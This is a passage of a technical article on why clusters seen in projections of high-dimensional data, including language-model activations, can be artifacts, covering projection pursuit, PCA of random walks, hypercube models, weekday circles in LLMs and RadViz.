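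Some software runs this kind of search automatically. ROBPCA, a method for detecting outliers, looks for projections in which a sample lies far from the rest, and it flagged 10 of the 40 tumor samples. Pires and Branco then simulated 500 similar data sets from normal distributions. ROBPCA typically flagged 12 of the 40 samples, when it should have flagged about one. With only five genes, it typically flagged two. Two other methods, which first reduce the data with PCA, worked about as well with 2,000 genes as with five.

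### Most directions show a bell curve

In 1984, Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved the seemingly opposite result that most projections of high-dimensional data look like a normal distribution, even when the data has structure. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) explains that this happens when there are many vectors with many coordinates, and the vectors have nearly the same length and are nearly at right angles to one another. A random direction gives each coordinate a small weight, and a sum of many small contributions tends toward a bell curve. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) covers a more general case, where the typical view is a mixture of normal distributions with a shared center. For example, if some activations are much longer than others, a typical view has a dense core and a thin halo but no separate groups.

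The two theorems are compatible because a randomly chosen projection will almost never be one of those that Pires and Branco construct.

Random views can also hide groups that exist. In the earlier example of a subspace cluster, two groups of prompts differed by 6 units in one of 4,096 coordinates. A random direction typically gives that coordinate a weight of about 1/64, which shrinks the gap to 0.09 units. The spread within each group stays at 1, so the two groups look like a single bell curve. *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012) uses this effect to explain why a normal distribution often fits data in one, two or three dimensions but very rarely fits high-dimensional data.

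Activations don't always meet the conditions. The vertical bars that Ning and colleagues traced had cosine similarities of around 0.9, far from right angles. When activations form a few large groups, each concentrated around a different direction, even a random view may separate the groups. A split along a random direction is therefore better evidence of clusters than a split along a direction picked for its gap. However, some unclustered data, such as the corners of a hypercube, also splits along many directions.

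### What a search can find in pure noise

If most views are bell curves, the exceptions may be the ones worth looking at. *Projection pursuit* methods, described by Huber (1985) in *Projection Pursuit*, use a computer to search for "interesting" projections, which usually means ones that are far from normally distributed. A 10-dimensional data set has 45 pairwise scatterplots, already more than most people have the patience to look through, according to a reference article also titled *Projection Pursuit*. Activations with 4,096 coordinates have about 8.4 million. Projection pursuit is still in use, and *Lifting the curse from high-dimensional data* combines it with clustering for biological data.

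Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, asked what such a search can find when there is nothing to find. Their data is pure noise, with independent normal coordinates of variance 1, and the answer depends on how *d*/*n* behaves as both numbers grow. Zhang, Ye and Wang (2023), in *A Computational Perspective on Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions*, list the results for views along a single direction:

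| d/n | Shapes that some direction shows |
|---|---|
| Grows without limit | Any shape |
| Settles above 1 | Any shape with variance below d/n − 1, but none with variance above (√(d/n) + 1)² |
| Settles below 1 | Some non-normal shapes, such as a normal distribution with a small part replaced, but none too far from normal |
| Shrinks to 0 | Only the normal distribution |

The variance is limited because a projection direction must have length 1. When there are more coordinates than points, a researcher can solve for a vector that puts every point where they want it, but a wide target may need a vector longer than 1. Shrinking the target shortens the vector, and the researcher can lengthen a vector that is too short by adding a component at right angles to all the data, which doesn't move the projected points. Every shape with finite variance is therefore available at some scale.

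If the search may use only a few coordinates at a time, however, all the views approach a normal distribution as the data grows and *d*/*n* settles at a constant. A plot of two individual coordinates of an activation is therefore much less prone to this problem than a plot along two fitted directions, although the most striking of 8.4 million such plots could still look unusual in a sample of ordinary size.

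In *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, Montanari and Zhou (2022) measured how far from normal a projection of noise can be, using the Wasserstein distance. This is roughly the root-mean-square distance the points would have to move to form a standard normal distribution. For *n* points in *d* dimensions, the largest distance over all single directions is exactly √(*d*/*n*) in the limit. They also proved that no projection can put all the points on a few spots once *n* is larger than *d*. In a two-dimensional picture, the points can't all lie on a smooth curve once *n* is more than 2*d*.

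### Shapes that exist and shapes that a computer can find

A computer can easily find the misleading view by solving linear equations when there are at least as many coordinates as points, but with fewer coordinates, a strange view may exist and be very hard to find. Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found*, described a set of shapes that a class of fast iterative algorithms can find.

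Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*, determined the exact set for projections onto a single direction, for a broad class of algorithms. In this class, the chosen direction changes by at most a fixed multiple of any small change in the data, and that multiple doesn't grow with the dimension. The class includes many gradient-based methods.

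Their answer is simplest for views that record only each point's distance from zero. A normally distributed value can be built as a random walk with many tiny steps of standard size 1. The algorithms can, in effect, make the steps larger or smaller depending on where the walk is, but the average squared change in step size can't exceed *d*/*n* at any time. The algorithms can find in noise exactly the shapes that a walk can reach within this limit. With many more points than coordinates, the limit is close to 0 and the walk has to stay nearly normal. Huang and colleagues think shapes outside the full set suggest real structure. Checking whether a particular picture falls outside it means solving a control problem, so the result doesn't give researchers a quick test.

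### 500 prompts and 100,000 tokens

A set of 500 prompts with 4,096-dimensional activations easily meets the theorem's conditions. Whatever labels a researcher gives the prompts, even by coin toss, some direction separates them perfectly. If the activations were pure noise with variance 1 in each coordinate, *d*/*n* would be 8.2, and the rule in the table would guarantee any shape with a variance below about 7.2. Two groups, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centers are 4.8 units apart meet that condition, so a search could find two clean groups of prompts in pure noise.

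The theorem doesn't cover a set of 100,000 tokens at the same width. A researcher can still arrange any 4,097 of them at will, but can't also choose where the rest land. Here √(*d*/*n*) is 0.20, so every direction through pure noise gives a distribution within 0.20 of the normal one, with a standard deviation of at most about 1.20. The two groups in the earlier example, which were 6 units apart, have an overall standard deviation of 3.2, so no search could produce them from this much noise.

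A search can still find small clumps. According to a result that Zhang and colleagues list, some direction puts about 400 of the 100,000 tokens into two piles of about 200, each nearly 3 standard deviations from the center, while the rest form a bell curve. A histogram bar 0.1 wide would normally hold about 44 tokens there, so either pile would stand out. A tight group at the edge of a searched view therefore deserves more suspicion than a split through the middle.

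The formula for random labels gives a similar result. With two equal groups, a direction fitted to meaningless labels on 100,000 tokens separates the group averages by about 0.4 standard deviations, so a plot of the tokens along that direction looks like one hump. This figure doesn't depend on the activations being spread evenly over all directions, because a fitted direction can use a coordinate with a tiny variance as easily as one with a large variance.

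However, tokens from the same passage are not independent. Suppose the 100,000 tokens come from 50 passages, and each passage has one label, such as its genre. There are then only 50 passage averages, and some direction separates them perfectly by genre, however the genres are assigned. The individual tokens separate less clearly the more they vary within a passage, but the relevant *n* may be closer to the number of passages than to the number of tokens.

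### Searched views and fixed views

A researcher needs to know how a view was chosen before deciding what a gap in it means. A *searched view* is one that a person or program selected because the points look separate in it. In work on language models, the clearest example is a linear probe, a direction fitted to separate activations with different labels. If the 500 prompts are plotted along a probe direction fitted to those same prompts, the theorem guarantees a perfect split, so the split is not evidence of anything. Projection pursuit produces searched views without labels. Paging through layers and pairs of components until groups appear is also a search, although a much smaller one. The first 20 principal components alone give 190 pairs.

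A *fixed view* is chosen without regard to separation. It could be a random direction or the first two principal components, since PCA uses only variance. In Montanari and Zhou's 2022 results, the first principal component of pure noise is the direction that reaches their maximum distance, but only because the points are spread more widely along it. For 500 prompts, the standard deviation would be about 3.9 instead of 1, yet the distribution would still be normal. This kind of noise therefore does not tend to produce a clear split along the first component, even when the theorem guarantees one along some other direction.

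A probe direction is a fixed view for any prompts that weren't used to fit it. If the labels were meaningless, new prompts form a single hump along it. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, show that this test can detect a bad direction but not find a good one. They studied searches that minimize excess kurtosis, a measure of shape that is 0 for a normal distribution and −2, its lowest possible value, when half the points sit at one value and half at another. If *n* data points have at least *n* − 1 dimensions of pure noise and *n* is even, some direction within the noise scores exactly −2. The search would choose it over the direction that separates the real groups, which scores higher because real groups have some spread.

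In their experiments, they added irrelevant coordinates to data with two real groups. The best possible classification stayed the same, but the search returned directions nearly at right angles to the true one. On new points, the kurtosis along these directions was close to 0, which correctly showed that they were worthless. With 12,800 new points, the test also ranked the true direction above the one the search had selected. But the search had never returned the true direction, so a researcher could not have chosen it.

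Restricting the search to a smaller subspace works better, provided the subspace contains the real groups. Grozavescu and Girolami assume a model whose equations identify that subspace. Researchers who study activations rarely know the subspace and would have to estimate it, for instance with PCA. With 1,024 coordinates and 4,096 points, searching the PCA estimate required a signal 2.4 times as strong as searching the known subspace, but with 32 coordinates and 262,144 points, PCA could detect the weaker signal. If something other than the groups causes more variation, PCA may find that first and discard the direction that separates the groups.

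Running PCA first limits how far a search for a direction can separate meaningless groups. If a researcher reduces the 500 activations to 50 components before fitting a direction, two equal groups with meaningless labels end up only about 0.7 standard deviations apart, instead of perfectly split.

### Curves that PCA draws from random walks

PCA has an artifact of its own when the points come in order, such as the states of a network at successive training steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, ran PCA on a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Each step went in a random direction, yet the plots showed smooth, regular curves. They proved that after *t* of *n* steps, the position along component *k* is proportional to

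(1/k) · cos(πkt/n)

The first two principal components of a high-dimensional random walk trace a parabola when plotted against each other. The first component holds 61% of the variance and the second 15%, so a researcher could easily believe that the network had followed a simple curved path. The variances in real training runs, including one of the image classifier ResNet-50, resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) describes similar waves in smooth noise. Dyer and Kording warn in a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), that the patterns that seem most intuitive in such plots can mislead.

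The curve alone can make points appear grouped at its ends. The cosine changes slowly near its extremes, so each outer tenth of the plot's width contains about 20% of the points, while the middle tenth contains about 6%. If the steps are evenly spaced, a thin but continuous band still connects the ends.

Uneven sampling can split that band in two. Suppose a researcher saves the network at each of the first 300 and last 300 steps of a 1,000-step run, and the network moves as a random walk. In high dimensions, the squared distance between two states is nearly proportional to the number of steps between them. Two states from the same block are fewer than 300 steps apart, and two from different blocks are at least 400 apart. PCA then shows two groups, which are also separate when distances are measured over all *d* coordinates. These are input-driven clusters, and saving the 400 missing steps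 would fill the gap between them. Calling them "early phase" and "late phase" would wrongly imply that the network went through a transition.

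## The hypercube: clusters in many views and none in the full space

A gap along a randomly chosen line is hard to dismiss, because nobody picked the line for its gap. Han (2014), in *A method for clustering high-dimensional data using 1D random projections*, reported that real data projected onto a random line forms two clear groups with high probability. Han and Mireille Boutin described the effect in sets of images in 2015. In 2018, Tarun Yellamraju and Boutin reported that different lines divided the same points differently, and that in the full space, points in the same group were hardly closer together than points in different groups.

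Boutin and Bradford (2019), in *A Highly Likely Clusterable Data Model with No Clusters*, built three models to find out what kind of data could behave this way. They call a division of the data a clustering only if the *between-group scatter* is larger than the *within-group scatter*. For two groups of equal size, the within-group scatter is the average squared distance from a point to the center of its group, and the between-group scatter is the squared distance from a group's center to the center of all the data.

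### Two distant groups

The first model has two normally distributed groups with variance 1 in each of *d* coordinates and centers a distance *a* apart. The within-group scatter is *d* and the between-group scatter is *a*²/4, so the groups count as clusters when *a* exceeds 2√*d*, which is 20 units in 100 dimensions.

As with the two groups of prompts in the previous section, projecting the points onto a random line shrinks the gap between the groups, here to about *a*/√*d* units, but not the spread within each group. With centers 20 units apart in 100 dimensions, the best cutoff along a typical random line puts 25% of the points in the wrong group. With centers 60 units apart, it misplaces 2%.

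In this model, random lines reliably reveal the groups only if the groups are also clusters in the full space. The model therefore can't explain the images, whose groups were not clusters there.

### The hypercube

In the second model, each coordinate is 0 or 1, chosen by a coin toss. The points are corners of a hypercube, the *d*-dimensional version of a cube. Along any one axis, about half of the points are at 0 and half at 1, with nothing in between.

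Suppose there are 100 coordinates and we divide the points into two groups by the first one. The squared distance between two points is the number of coordinates in which they differ. Two points in the same group agree on the first coordinate and differ, on average, in half of the other 99, so their expected squared distance is 49.5. Two points in different groups also differ in the first coordinate, so their expected squared distance is 50.5. Squared distances vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 5, so a pair from the same group is closer than a pair from different groups only about 56% of the time, counting ties as half. The silhouette score for this grouping is 1 along the first axis and about 0.01 over all 100 coordinates.

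Each of the other 99 axes splits the points just as cleanly, but into different groups. A plot of any two coordinates shows four tight groups at the corners of a square. There are 4,950 such plots, and no two show the same four groups. No division of the points produces clusters in the full space, because every division puts some neighboring corners of the hypercube, just 1 unit apart, in different groups.

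But projecting onto a random line mixes all 100 coordinates, and the distribution of the projected points looks like a bell curve, as Diaconis and Freedman's theorem predicts. PCA doesn't help, because all the coordinates have the same variance.

### The stretched box

The third model stretches the hypercube into a box. The first two edges have length 1, and each later squared edge is *r* times the one before it. When *r* = 1.2, each later edge is about 10% longer than the one before it. In three dimensions, the squared edges are 1, 1 and *r*, so splitting the box along its longest edge gives a between-group scatter of *r*/4 and a within-group scatter of 1/2. By Boutin and Bradford's definition, the split is a clustering only if *r* is more than 2, and the same limit holds in any number of dimensions.

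They drew a million random directions for each of several stretches and dimensions, and measured the share whose projection separated two opposite faces of the box, with more scatter between the two groups than within them. Without any stretch, this share approaches zero as the dimension grows, but at a stretch of 1.2 it stays at about 10%.

This is a fairly low bar. If each projected group is roughly normal, it means the centers are 2 standard deviations apart. At that distance, a second hump only begins to appear, and the best cutoff still misplaces 16% of the points.

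Whether the box has "no clusters" also depends on the definition of a cluster. At a stretch of 2, no two points in the same half of the box are farther apart than any two points in opposite halves, and in many dimensions the silhouette score is about 0.45. Many people would call those halves clusters. At a stretch of 1.2, the score is about 0.16, and Boutin and Bradford's description fits better.

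### Looking for the box in real data

*A New Model for Natural Groupings in High-Dimensional Data* (2019) distinguishes a *cluster*, where points accumulate in the full space, from a *grouping*, which is any meaningful division of the points. Boutin and Coupkova searched 1,797 images of handwritten digits, with 64 pixels each, for lines that show a clear split, and selected four. Each image falls on one side of each split, which gives 16 possible combinations. Four combinations contained no images, so some of the features must be rare or linked, unlike the coin tosses of the hypercube. The images in another combination split again, into shapes like a 4 and shapes like a 6.

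The lines came from a search, but with 28 images for every coordinate, searching pure noise could not have produced splits this large. In *Modeling high-dimensional data with a multivariate Bernoulli distribution*, Boutin, Coupkova and Morosin (2026) propose using such splits to compress data, with one bit for each grouping.

Bradford, Yellamraju and Boutin (2020), in *Clustering small datasets in high-dimension by random projection*, compare this kind of data to a classroom. One could group the students by whether they wear glasses or by whether they live on campus, and neither grouping is the only correct one. To find such groupings, they project half of the points onto random lines, keep the line with the cleanest split, and test that split on the other half. They measure how clean a split is by *W*, the share of the variance along the line that remains within the two groups. Cutting a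 normal distribution in the middle gives a *W* of about 0.36, and a split passes if its *W* is significantly lower.

With 50 random lines and as few as 200 points, real data sets of handwritten digits and mushrooms passed in more than 60% of runs. Splits that passed were usually confirmed on further points. In a separate comparison with artificial data, the method typically reported one group for normal noise and two for a box with a stretch of about 1.2.

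### Activations as sums of features

The box closely matches a popular account of neural network activations. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. In the strong version, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an activation is approximately a sum of these directions, called *features*, each multiplied by the strength of its concept in the input. If every feature were either absent or present at a fixed strength, and all the directions were at right angles, activations would be the corners of a box whose edge lengths are those strengths.

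Real activations would differ from this ideal. Most features are probably active on few inputs, and a feature present in 1% of tokens would give one large pile and one small one. A feature's strength can also vary, which spreads out the small pile. A network may also have more features than coordinates, so their directions can't all be at right angles.

That overlap can have little effect. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64. If 20 other features of equal strength are active, they blur each pile by only about 7% of the gap between the piles.

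If the hypothesis is right, clusters should often appear in one subspace and not in another. Each plot shows only the features whose directions it includes, so a grouping can be real even if other plots don't show it.

For example, in a small experiment in *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours and seven days, and ran PCA on the activations of the day's token. Differences between hours account for 99% of the variance along the first component, and differences between days account for 96% in the plane of the second and third. A researcher who looked only at the first component could have concluded that the model doesn't distinguish weekdays. The prompts differed only in hour and day, so these two factors were bound to dominate, but the model could have represented both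 along the same directions instead of almost entirely separate ones.

### What a split says about the inputs

If a split along one direction also holds for new inputs, a researcher can conclude that some feature separates the two groups. But the split doesn't show that the inputs form two kinds, each with members that are alike in most respects. Two kinds would differ in many features at once.

The hypercube shows how many it takes. Suppose two groups of points have opposite values in some of the 100 coordinates, and the remaining coordinates are still coin tosses:

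| Coordinates in which the groups differ | Expected squared distance within a group | Expected squared distance across groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 45 | 55 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 0.18 |
| 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 10 | 90 | 0.67 |

The groups have to differ in about 60 of the 100 features to reach 0.5, which is reasonable by the usual rule of thumb. But a plot along any one feature in which they differ looks exactly the same whether there are 80 such features or one.

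In a real network, one strong feature can outweigh many weak ones, as in the box. A high score over all *d* coordinates could therefore come from a single feature, so a researcher who wants to claim to have found a kind needs to show the separation along several unrelated directions.

### Evidence for single directions

Many experiments support the hypothesis for particular features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes linear probes that recover the positions of the pieces in the board game Othello from the activations of a model trained on move sequences. It also describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased this feature's strength, the model wrote more about the bridge. This intervention is stronger evidence than a probe or a plot, because information can be present in an activation without affecting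 the output.

The survey also lists counterexamples and warns that evidence that one feature is linear doesn't justify claiming that another is. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many high-level properties are approximately linear, but cites studies suggesting that more complex ones, such as a model's refusal to answer, occupy several dimensions.

### Days of the week on a circle

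The best-known counterexample to the idea that each concept has one direction comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions and plotted what each group contributed to the activations. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in the right order.

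The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first measured how strongly the whole feature was present. A standard plot of the first two components would not have shown them.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation's position on the circle to a different day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so a circle in a plot doesn't mean the model can calculate with it.

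A circle can produce misleading splits when a plot shows only one direction through it. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and we project them onto the line through Wednesday and the center. Wednesday lands at 1, Tuesday and Thursday at 0.62, Monday and Friday at −0.22, and Saturday and Sunday at −0.90. Saturday is as close to Friday as it is to Sunday on the circle, but a researcher who saw only this projection might call it a "weekend" direction. Projecting onto the line through Monday would pair Thursday with Friday in the same way.

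Engels and colleagues still consider these features linear in a broader sense, because each lies in a low-dimensional subspace. They propose that activations are sums of features, each with one or more dimensions. This revision keeps the box model's main prediction, that different subspaces show different groupings. But it means that a split along one direction may be a slice through a circle instead of a feature switching on and off.

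### Seven clusters or a continuous ring

A circle drawn through seven points, one for each day of the week, may be only a convenient curve. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted the activation slightly toward the previous day, which suggested that the space between the days represents time. Gupta and colleagues found that clock hours shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

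They also moved activations around the ring in equal steps at layer 2. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as expected if the model had seven separate states. When they made the same change at layer 28, close to the output, the output changed much more smoothly.

In ordinary web text, however, the seven groups are hard to see. Gupta and colleagues collected excerpts ending in a weekday, used a third of them to find the plane of the ring, and plotted the rest. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighboring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart.

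They then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each, which removed whatever the preceding text had added to all of them. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven clear clusters appeared. The subtraction alone could not have lined up the days the same way for every excerpt, so these clusters are good evidence of a grouping that other features had hidden.

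### Curved features without gaps

Other concepts may be continuous. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that curved sets of activations are common in language models. Moving an activation smoothly along such a curve changed the output smoothly in tasks involving colors and temperatures. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that colors may behave differently from weekdays, which have only seven values. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) finds that the positions of stars and constellations lie on a sphere in the activations of Mistral Large 2.

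Curved features can be mistaken for two groups even when there is no gap. Points spread evenly over a sphere are also spread evenly when projected onto any line through its center, which gives a *W* of 0.25. Points spread evenly around a circle pile up at both ends of the line, which gives a *W* of 0.19. Both values are well below the 0.36 of a normal distribution, so Bradford and colleagues' test could report two groups in either case. A histogram would show that the sphere's points are evenly spread, but the circle's two piles look like groups until one plots a second direction.

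Gaps can also come from uneven sampling, as with the saved training steps. Prompts that mention only red, green and blue may give three clusters that would merge if the prompts included the colors in between.

### What whitening does to a split

Boutin and Bradford point out that whitening, which equalizes the variances, turns the stretched box back into the hypercube. Every axis still splits the points perfectly, but random lines almost never do. With a stretch of 1.2 in 100 dimensions, whitening lowers the silhouette score for the longest edge from about 0.16 to 0.01.

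The same happens to the two groups of prompts that are 6 units apart in one of 4,096 coordinates. The variance along that coordinate is 10, so whitening divides its values by √10, which shrinks the gap to 1.9 and the standard deviation within each group to 0.32. The gap is still six times the standard deviation, so a plot along the coordinate looks the same as before. But PCA can no longer find that coordinate, because all the variances are equal, and the full-space silhouette score drops from 0.002 to 0.0002. These figures hold if the researcher estimates the variances from many more prompts than coordinates.

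Whether whitening makes sense depends on what the large variances represent. In one of Boutin and Coupkova's examples, artificial images contain several objects, and a darker object corresponds to a longer edge of the box. Whitening gives faint objects, which may be noise, the same weight as dark ones. But if the largest variances come from something irrelevant, such as a few outlier coordinates, whitening can reveal a grouping that they hid.

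*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. The difference matters for clusters because a reversible linear transformation, such as whitening, can change distances and angles, though it can't change whether a flat boundary separates two groups. A claim that some direction separates French from English therefore still holds after whitening, but a claim that French and English form clusters may not.

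### Comparing groupings across subspaces

Visualization researchers have built tools for data that groups differently in different subspaces. *Pattern Trails* (Jäckle, Blumenschein and colleagues, 2017) places the projections of several subspaces side by side and marks how patterns change from one to the next. It orders the subspaces using a similarity measure, which also helps users group those that show similar patterns.

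*EvoSets* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) compares groups by their members instead of their positions. It projects the data using a chosen set of coordinates, finds groups in the resulting plot with a clustering algorithm, and repeats this for other sets of coordinates. For each group in one plot, it calculates what share of the members land in each group of another plot. A group persists if its members stay together, and diverges if they spread over several groups. The algorithm looks for groups in the plot, so the comparison also includes any false groups the projection creates.

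On the hypercube, a plot of the second coordinate would split a group defined by the first coordinate in half. Both groupings are real, so failing to persist across plots doesn't count against either. Persistence can also be trivial. A plot of coordinates 1 and 2 and a plot of coordinates 1 and 3 both separate the points by coordinate 1, because both include it. If a group stays together across subspaces that have no directions in common, its members share several features, which is the evidence needed to call them a kind.

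A table with 10 coordinates has 1,013 subspaces made from two or more of them, and one with 4,096 has about 10^1233, which is too many to check. EvoSets narrows the choice with an automatic search and also lets users select and weight coordinates. For activations, single coordinates are often a poor starting point because a feature's direction can involve many of them. It makes more sense to compare subspaces built from principal components or from directions fitted to other inputs.

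## RadViz and the scoring of projections on tabular data

A researcher can avoid choosing between subspaces by putting every coordinate into one picture. RadViz, short for radial visualization, does this for tables with a modest number of named columns, such as the amounts of different acids in olive oil. It spaces one anchor per column evenly around a circle. Each anchor pulls on a row with a strength equal to the row's value in that column, and the row settles where the pulls balance. Pagliosa and Telea (2019), in *RadViz++*, give the position as a weighted average of the anchors:

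P = Σ x_j v_j / Σ x_j

Here x_j is the row's value in column *j*, and v_j is the position of that column's anchor. Most versions first rescale every column to run from 0 to 1.

### Different rows on the same spot

Suppose a table has four columns, with anchors at the right (1, 0), top (0, 1), left (−1, 0) and bottom (0, −1) of the circle. The row (1, 0, 1, 0) lands halfway between the right and left anchors, at the center. The row (0, 1, 0, 1) lands halfway between the top and bottom anchors, so the two rows coincide at the center although they differ in every column. If we swap the anchors of the second and third columns, the first row moves to (0.5, 0.5) and the second to (−0.5, −0.5).

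Reordering the anchors cannot separate (0.1, 0, 0, 0) from (1, 0, 0, 0). RadViz places both on the first feature's anchor because it divides each row by its total, which removes the row's size. Zhu, Dai and Maitra (2019) point out in *Fully Three-dimensional Radial Visualization* that, in general, RadViz maps every line through the origin to a single point.

The division can also split a group. The rows (0.01, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.01, 0, 0) are only 0.014 apart in the data, but they land on different anchors, 1.41 apart. In a table where other rows have values up to 1, a tight cluster of rows like these, each with a single small nonzero value, would appear as four separate groups.

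### Choosing the order of the anchors

Rotating or mirroring the circle doesn't change which points look close, so *d* anchors have (*d* − 1)!/2 distinct orders, or 181,440 for ten anchors. *Towards Enhancing RadViz Analysis and Interpretation* (Angelini, Blasilli and colleagues, 2019) describes exploring all the orders as intractable and uses heuristics instead. The chosen order can change which attributes seem to dominate the data. In a film data set with about 20 million possible orders, budget, gross and number of screens seemed to dominate in the original order, but sentiment and ratings did after the anchors were rearranged to reduce misplaced points (Angelini, Blasilli and colleagues, 2022, *Effectiveness Error*).

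A RadViz picture is a searched view if the researcher chose the column order that best separates the groups. Di Caro, Frias-Martinez and Frias-Martinez (2010), in *Analyzing the role of dimension arrangement for data visualization in Radviz*, tried every order for tables of up to eight columns. They scored each picture with the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within groups to the distances between their centers and is lower for better separation. They then measured quality by dividing the index of the original data by the index of the picture. A value above 1 means the groups look more separate in the picture than they are in the data, so pictures that exaggerate the separation score higher.

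They also found that quality rose as tables grew from four columns to eight. But four columns allow only three distinct orders around the RadViz circle, while eight allow 2,520, so the best pictures may have improved partly because there were more to choose from.

Pagliosa and Telea order the anchors by the correlations between columns, without using class labels. On a table of 2,100 small patches of outdoor photographs, with 18 measurements each, RadViz showed no clear groups with the original order and two with the new one. Because the correlations determine the order, the picture is a fixed view, although RadViz could still have distorted the split.

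### Star coordinates

Star coordinates use the same anchors but leave out the division, so a row is plotted at Σ x_j v_j. The rows (0.1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) are then at different distances from the center, but (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) still coincide. Because the map is linear and the anchors are evenly spaced, the picture is an ordinary orthogonal projection, enlarged by a factor of √(*d*/2). A gap in the picture is therefore a gap in the rescaled data, as in a PCA plot.

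In *A comparative study between RadViz and Star Coordinates*, Rubio-Sánchez, Raya and colleagues (2015) concluded that the division in RadViz usually does more harm than good. It distorts the data nonlinearly and makes it harder to detect outliers and estimate a row's original values. In *A Survey Of Radial Projection Techniques*, Neuhold, Aydin and Regitnig (2020) explain that outliers are hard to detect because RadViz keeps every point inside the polygon formed by the anchors, so an extreme row can't land far from the rest.

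Rubio-Sánchez and colleagues found RadViz useful for sparse data, where most values in a row are 0. A row with one dominant value lands near that column's anchor, so a reader can see which column dominates. In star coordinates, several moderate values could put a row in the same place.

RadViz also suits compositional data, in which each row lists shares of a whole and the row's total carries no information. *Fully Three-dimensional Radial Visualization* (2021), a later version of the paper by Zhu and colleagues, used a three-dimensional RadViz to compare the chemical composition of Longquan celadon, a Chinese ceramic, with that of imitations from Jingdezhen.

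### What carries over to activations

Activations have thousands of coordinates, which rarely have names and can be negative. Negative values can put a point far outside the circle. With the four anchors above, the row (1, −0.9, 0, 0) has a total of 0.1 and lands at (10, −9). An activation and its exact opposite always land in the same place, because the minus signs cancel. Taking absolute values keeps the points inside the circle but still puts opposites in the same place.

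Rescaling each coordinate to run from 0 to 1 avoids negative values, but then the points pile up near the center. Ficorella, Santucci and Lenti (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Issues in Radial Axes Plots for High-Dimensional Data Visualization*, show this in a table with 20 columns. If the rescaled values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, a row's typical distance from the center is about 0.58/√*d* of the radius, where *d* is the number of columns. This is 0.13 for 20 columns and 0.009 for 4,096.

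Zooming in wouldn't help much. With so many coordinates, each row's values add up to nearly the same total, so the picture is close to a star coordinates plot along two arbitrary directions, and most such views look like a bell curve. Finding a better column order is also impractical, since the ordering methods that Pagliosa and Telea reviewed mostly work for a few tens of columns.

The effect of RadViz's division matters for activations because cosine distance also ignores length and can exaggerate differences between activations that are all close to zero.

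RadViz may be a better match for the features that sparse autoencoders extract from activations. These features usually have non-negative strengths, most of which are 0, and researchers often name the features. A plot of eight chosen features could show which one is strongest in each token. But tokens in which none of the eight is active have no position, because their strengths total 0. A token with only one active feature is placed at that feature's anchor, however weak the feature is. Groups at the anchors would also appear in any sufficiently sparse data, so they wouldn't be evidence that the network sorts its inputs into eight kinds.

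### Scores for a picture

Visualization researchers have developed many scores for how faithful a projection is. *Trustworthiness* penalizes false neighbors. For each point *i*, it considers the *k* nearest points in the picture and picks out those that are not among the *k* nearest in the data:

T = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σ_i Σ_j (rank(i, j) − k)

The inner sum runs over the false neighbors *j* of point *i*, and rank(i, j) is the position of *j* when all other points are sorted by distance from *i* in the data. With *k* = 7, a false neighbor that is the 300th nearest point in the data adds 293 to the sum. *Continuity* uses the same formula with the picture and the data swapped, so it penalizes missing neighbors.

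Both scores reach 1 for a perfect picture. A picture with randomly placed points scores about 0.5 if *k* is much smaller than *n*, so a trustworthiness of 0.55 is poor.

Trustworthiness and continuity use only the ranks of distances, so they don't measure how wide a gap is. When PCA reduced the four points A, B, C and D to a line, the silhouette score rose from 0.68 to 1, but every point kept its nearest neighbor, so trustworthiness and continuity were both 1 for *k* = 1. The impostor data sets of Bergam and colleagues keep all distances in the same order as the original, so a t-SNE picture gets exactly the same trustworthiness and continuity whether the clusters in the data are strong or almost nonexistent.

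*Stress* adds up the squared differences between distances in the data and distances in the picture, usually after rescaling the picture. Lower values are better. Stress can detect that kind of exaggeration, but its value is hard to interpret. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) ask what a stress of 0.2 means, and whether the *k* of trustworthiness should match the perplexity of t-SNE.

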